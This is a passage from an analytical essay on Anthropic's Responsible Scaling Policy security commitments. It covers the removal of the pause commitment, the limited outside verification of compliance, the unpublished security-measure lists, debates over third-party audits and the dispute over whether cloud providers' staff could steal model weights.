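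Anthropic would probably have done some of the work without the policy. It had discussed multi-party control in "Frontier Model Security" in July 2023, two months before it published the policy, and any company with such valuable files has a commercial reason to protect them. The policy most likely contributed by setting a common target and a date. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken.

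That effort may also have delayed other security work. Routine improvements, such as cleaning up old accounts, also protect a company's research and its customers' data, but they count for little under a standard defined by the theft of weights. If the same staff would have done that work, the policy could have made the weights safer while leaving other weaknesses in place for longer.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

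Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

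Anthropic also found that its tests gave less definite answers than it had expected. It said that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic could not dismiss a triggered test and resume training without confirming that the model was not close to the threshold. It could respond at ASL-3 by activating safeguards it had already prepared, but it doubted that it could prepare the safeguards for higher levels alone, and cited RAND's finding that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible". A pause at those levels might therefore have lasted for years.

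This explanation helps settle whether the pause rule had any effect. Anthropic could meet the rule at ASL-3 by paying for security, and it did not report having to pause. It removed the commitment before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be extremely difficult.

In GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that the old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to costly safeguards or a pause. They thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They were less worried than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise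 it would not keep.

Their argument is strongest for the higher levels, where Anthropic had no clear way to meet its requirements. They do not explain why the company could not have kept a narrower rule for ASL-3, which it had shown to be feasible.

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay development, both about models that could greatly accelerate the work of large research teams. One applies if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, and the other if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic also promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do, but GovAI points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep that promise.

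## Whether anyone outside could check the promises

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised procedures "to ensure verifiable compliance" with its other commitments, but it did not say who should be able to verify that compliance. Most of the procedures let people inside the company, or under contract to it, check on one another.

| Check | Who would learn the result | What Anthropic promised the public |
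|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report by the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing |
| Tests of a model's abilities | The board and the Trust | Results after release, "where possible" |
| Anonymous reports of non-compliance, from ASL-3 | An "appropriate reporting chain" | Nothing |
| SOC 2 certification and external security reviews | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Contracts with distribution partners | Anthropic and the partner | Nothing |
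| Changes to the policy | Everyone | The new text, before it took effect |
| Fuller lists of security measures | Everyone | The lists, after RAND published its report |

The public would see the rules and some test results, but very little about whether the model weights were secure. Anthropic did not promise to announce a theft. At ASL-3 it would exchange information about incidents with other AI developers, within security and legal limits, and this might have covered a theft that threatened national security.

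### Checks inside the company

The Responsible Scaling Officer's quarterly report to the trustees had to note "any deficiencies in implementation", and the officer had to report substantial failures sooner. But the officer was also in charge of carrying out the policy, so these were reports on their own work. The trustees had no power under the policy to send someone else to check. They gained a similar power in April 2026, when, according to Anthropic's log of changes, version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

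Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously, but only as part of reaching ASL-3. It had set one up by May 2024, a year before it activated ASL-3. When a commentator asked for details, an Anthropic employee replied that publishing the policy mattered little compared with whether the company upheld it, and said that it did. The employee added that publishing internal documents took time and invited misreading. The commentator suggested that Anthropic could instead show such policies to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on them. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated version of the reporting policy.

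A complaint made through this system would normally stay inside the company. The 2023 policy did not cover staff who wanted to raise a concern in public. Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticise a company, and in version 2.0 Anthropic promised not to use them to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

Employees are probably best placed to notice weak security, because they can ask themselves how they would steal the weights. A researcher who found that this would be easy had good grounds for a complaint under the 2023 policy. Version 2.2 weakened this check in May 2025 by excluding theft by staff with access to the systems that process the weights, so the same discovery would no longer show that Anthropic had broken its policy.

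### Outside reviewers and partners

The ASL-2 measures included "mandatory external reviews" and outside validation "like SOC 2 compliance". In a Type 2 audit, the more demanding version of SOC 2, auditors also test whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. By May 2025 Anthropic had passed a Type 2 audit and held several other certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

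These certifications are outside evidence that Anthropic runs an orderly security programme. They do not establish whether Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard, because auditors can approve a company's controls without judging whether a terrorist group or a rival could steal a model's weights.

Version 2.0 called for plans to audit the ASL-3 security programme and report the findings to Anthropic's management. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic said outside auditors had examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It did not name the auditors or publish their findings. The audits may have made the weights safer, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the auditors concluded.

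Anthropic separately promised that its contracts would bind distribution partners, such as the cloud companies that offer Claude to their own customers, to "the same or similar safety measures", with security as an example. By 2025 it required partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insider threats, penetration testing and an approval process for access to deployed models. The contracts give Anthropic a remedy if a partner is careless, but outsiders cannot read them, and the terms alone would not show whether a partner complies.

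In 2023 Anthropic proposed external audits as a means of verification only at ASL-4, in what it called a "possible sketch". In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared version 1.0 of the policy with the British government's guidance for AI companies. They thought ASL-4 was too late and recommended that audits begin at ASL-3. They pointed to aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and government inspectors check the manufacturers.

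Their detailed proposals concern tests of what models can do, and they say little about security. They suggest that Anthropic could commit to round-the-clock security monitoring at higher levels, but do not discuss SOC 2 or the external reviews already required at ASL-2. Their case for earlier audits applies at least as well to security, however. Anthropic promised to publish some results from its capability tests, which other researchers could compare with their own experience of the model, but outsiders need a company's permission to test how well it guards its weights.

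### The missing lists

The promise to publish fuller lists of security measures was the easiest security promise to check, since anyone could see whether Anthropic had published them. RAND's report came out in late May 2024. In October, Stein-Perlman pointed out in the discussion of his post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that Anthropic had never published the ASL-3 list.

By then Anthropic had replaced the policy that contained the promise with version 2.0, which did not include the promised additions for either level. But on the day it released version 2.0, Anthropic published a separate 17-item description of its planned ASL-3 security.

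This description restored much of what the new policy had left out. Researchers would work with tools that gave them no direct access to the weights, more than one person would have to authorise access, and Anthropic would restrict knowledge of training techniques. It also added measures missing from the 2023 appendix, such as multiple clearance levels for staff and a council of executives to oversee security. But Anthropic called the plans "non-binding". It said that many of the measures were already in place but did not say which, although it had promised to list those it had implemented. Stein-Perlman still welcomed the plans, arguing that a company unwilling to commit to specific measures should at least share what it intends to do.

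Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025 came closer because it described controls that were in operation, some in useful detail. For example, an employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. But the report covered only selected measures, and Anthropic noted that its summary table was incomplete.

The report does not mention three items from the 2023 appendix and containment section: sweeps of the premises, a limit on model use for each set of credentials, and the need-to-know rule for training techniques. Anthropic may have introduced all three and left them out to save space, but readers can't tell without a full list. Anthropic referred readers to its security website for its ASL-2 controls, but it did not present the site as the list it had promised in 2023.

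Anthropic therefore kept the ASL-3 promise in part, a year after RAND's report and after it had removed the promise from the policy. There are reasonable excuses for this, since Anthropic could hardly publish a complete list of implemented ASL-3 measures before it had finished implementing them, and a detailed account of a company's defences can help an attacker. These excuses are weaker for the ASL-2 list, because those measures were supposed to be in force already and Anthropic must have known about the need for secrecy when it made the promise.

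Anthropic's own review of its compliance did not mention the lists. When it released version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four cases, all involving testing, in which it had not met the full letter of the 2023 policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic may not have considered the lists overdue, because it had set no deadline and said only that they would follow RAND's report. Still, since it reported a three-day delay in testing, it could also have explained why the two public lists had not appeared more than four months after that report.

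An outsider who complains that such a promise was broken may find that the company no longer considers itself bound by it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model. In 2025 a journalist asked why it had not done so. According to *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

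### Whether anyone could carry out an audit

After version 2.0 replaced specific measures with general aims, it mattered more who decided whether Anthropic had met those aims. Stein-Perlman observed that the procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He wanted the policy to be strict enough to work even if a less cautious company adopted it, which required strong third-party audits.

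An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no third party able to do such an audit. METR, the obvious candidate, had said publicly that it did not have that role. Anthropic had promised to seek comments from outside experts and to fund new testing organisations, but the employee considered a third-party audit "a fabricated option" for now.

Stein-Perlman answered that METR had been keen to try. METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation in its earlier work with AI companies, and confidentiality agreements had limited what it could say. Anthropic could give it better access before releasing a model and let it publish its findings. He added that an audit could also cover security.

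A METR representative then joined the discussion and partly agreed with both sides. The representative said METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. But the companies' limited willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for checks that took less work, such as going through a list of good practices or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. The representative thought it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic was eager for oversight and simply had nobody to provide it.

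The employee's argument was weaker for security than for tests of dangerous abilities. Few organisations in 2024 could judge whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, but specialist firms had been testing companies' defences for decades. RAND's report also sorted defences into security levels, which an auditor could have used as a standard. Within seven months Anthropic reported that third parties had audited the design of its ASL-3 controls, so it could evidently find auditors. It was still unclear whether Anthropic would let them publish their conclusions.

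Anthropic moved some way towards outside review in later versions of the policy. According to GovAI, version 3.0 requires an independent third party to review a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the report before publication. GovAI describes the threshold for "highly capable" as very high, so most models would not trigger a review.

### The dispute over cloud providers

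In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, tried to judge from public information whether Anthropic was meeting its security standard. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), covered version 2.2 of the policy, which required Anthropic to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.

Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many parts of the world, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights were in many of these companies' data centres. A senior executive at one of them could order a theft by staff with physical access to the machines. He doubted that Anthropic could stop this or independently confirm the records of who had entered the building. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach, although he did not think its use of these data centres was especially reckless.

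Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could take the weights even with its executives' support. Clinton answered by email that version 2.2 had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. The rest of his answer was off the record.

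The two replies are compatible, but Anthropic needs the exclusion only if its protections aren't strong enough to stop a cloud company's staff. With the exclusion, Anthropic would not be in breach even if those staff could steal the weights.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise thought that the attack was outside the policy's scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He said he had asked between five and fifteen people and that none outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated that the broader reading would increase the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

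Version 2.2 defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". A technician who can walk up to a server arguably has that access, even without permission to use the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used the wider wording. On his narrower reading, Anthropic still had to protect the weights against most data centre staff. His impression was that it did, though he was not familiar with all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

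By the end, Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether staff without authorisation could get the weights out. Habryka thought they probably could, but he did not know what protections the providers had. Clinton presumably knew but could not say. Such secrecy is reasonable, since describing a defence in public may help people defeat it. An auditor with access to the providers' systems could have reported a conclusion without revealing the details.

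Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A low chance of an attempt is a good reason for Anthropic to spend its effort elsewhere, but it does not show that the company is highly protected against one.

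The 2023 policy had no exclusion for sophisticated insiders, so Clinton could not have given the second answer under it. The policy also included industrial espionage among the threats. But Anthropic could have claimed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are richer than many states, were among the ten or so groups the policy excluded for having state-level resources. Later versions worded this exclusion more narrowly, and Habryka relied partly on that wording when he argued that it did not cover the cloud companies.

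The 2023 appendix also suggested "restricting third-party services from accessing weights directly". Running Claude on another company's machines seems to conflict with this, unless the phrase refers only to outside software. Anthropic never had to clarify what it meant, because it had no ASL-3 models while version 1.0 was in force.

### Whether the promises were achievable

Habryka said he cared less about this weakness than about whether the policy meant anything. He had long thought Anthropic's security commitments were "unrealistically aggressive". People around the company had told him the commitments ought to be aggressive because security was so important.

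Habryka mainly criticized the protection against states that Anthropic had sketched for ASL-4. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic's employees that they could not achieve it and would change the standard before they had to meet it. Many dismissed his view, citing Clinton's greater expertise. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, Karnofsky wrote that he now had a better sense of how hard it was to protect weights against the strongest attackers.

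These events support Habryka on ASL-4, but the evidence on ASL-3 is less clear. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard eight days before announcing that it had met the standard. The timing led critics to ask whether its security would have satisfied the previous wording. Anthropic had published the change and its reasons, but outsiders could not tell whether it had needed to lower the requirement.

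Habryka also thought that the ambitious promises had done harm. He recalled people telling him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. A very demanding target can still be useful inside a company, where staff know how far they are from reaching it, but people outside didn't know this, and some seem to have assumed that Anthropic would reach the target.
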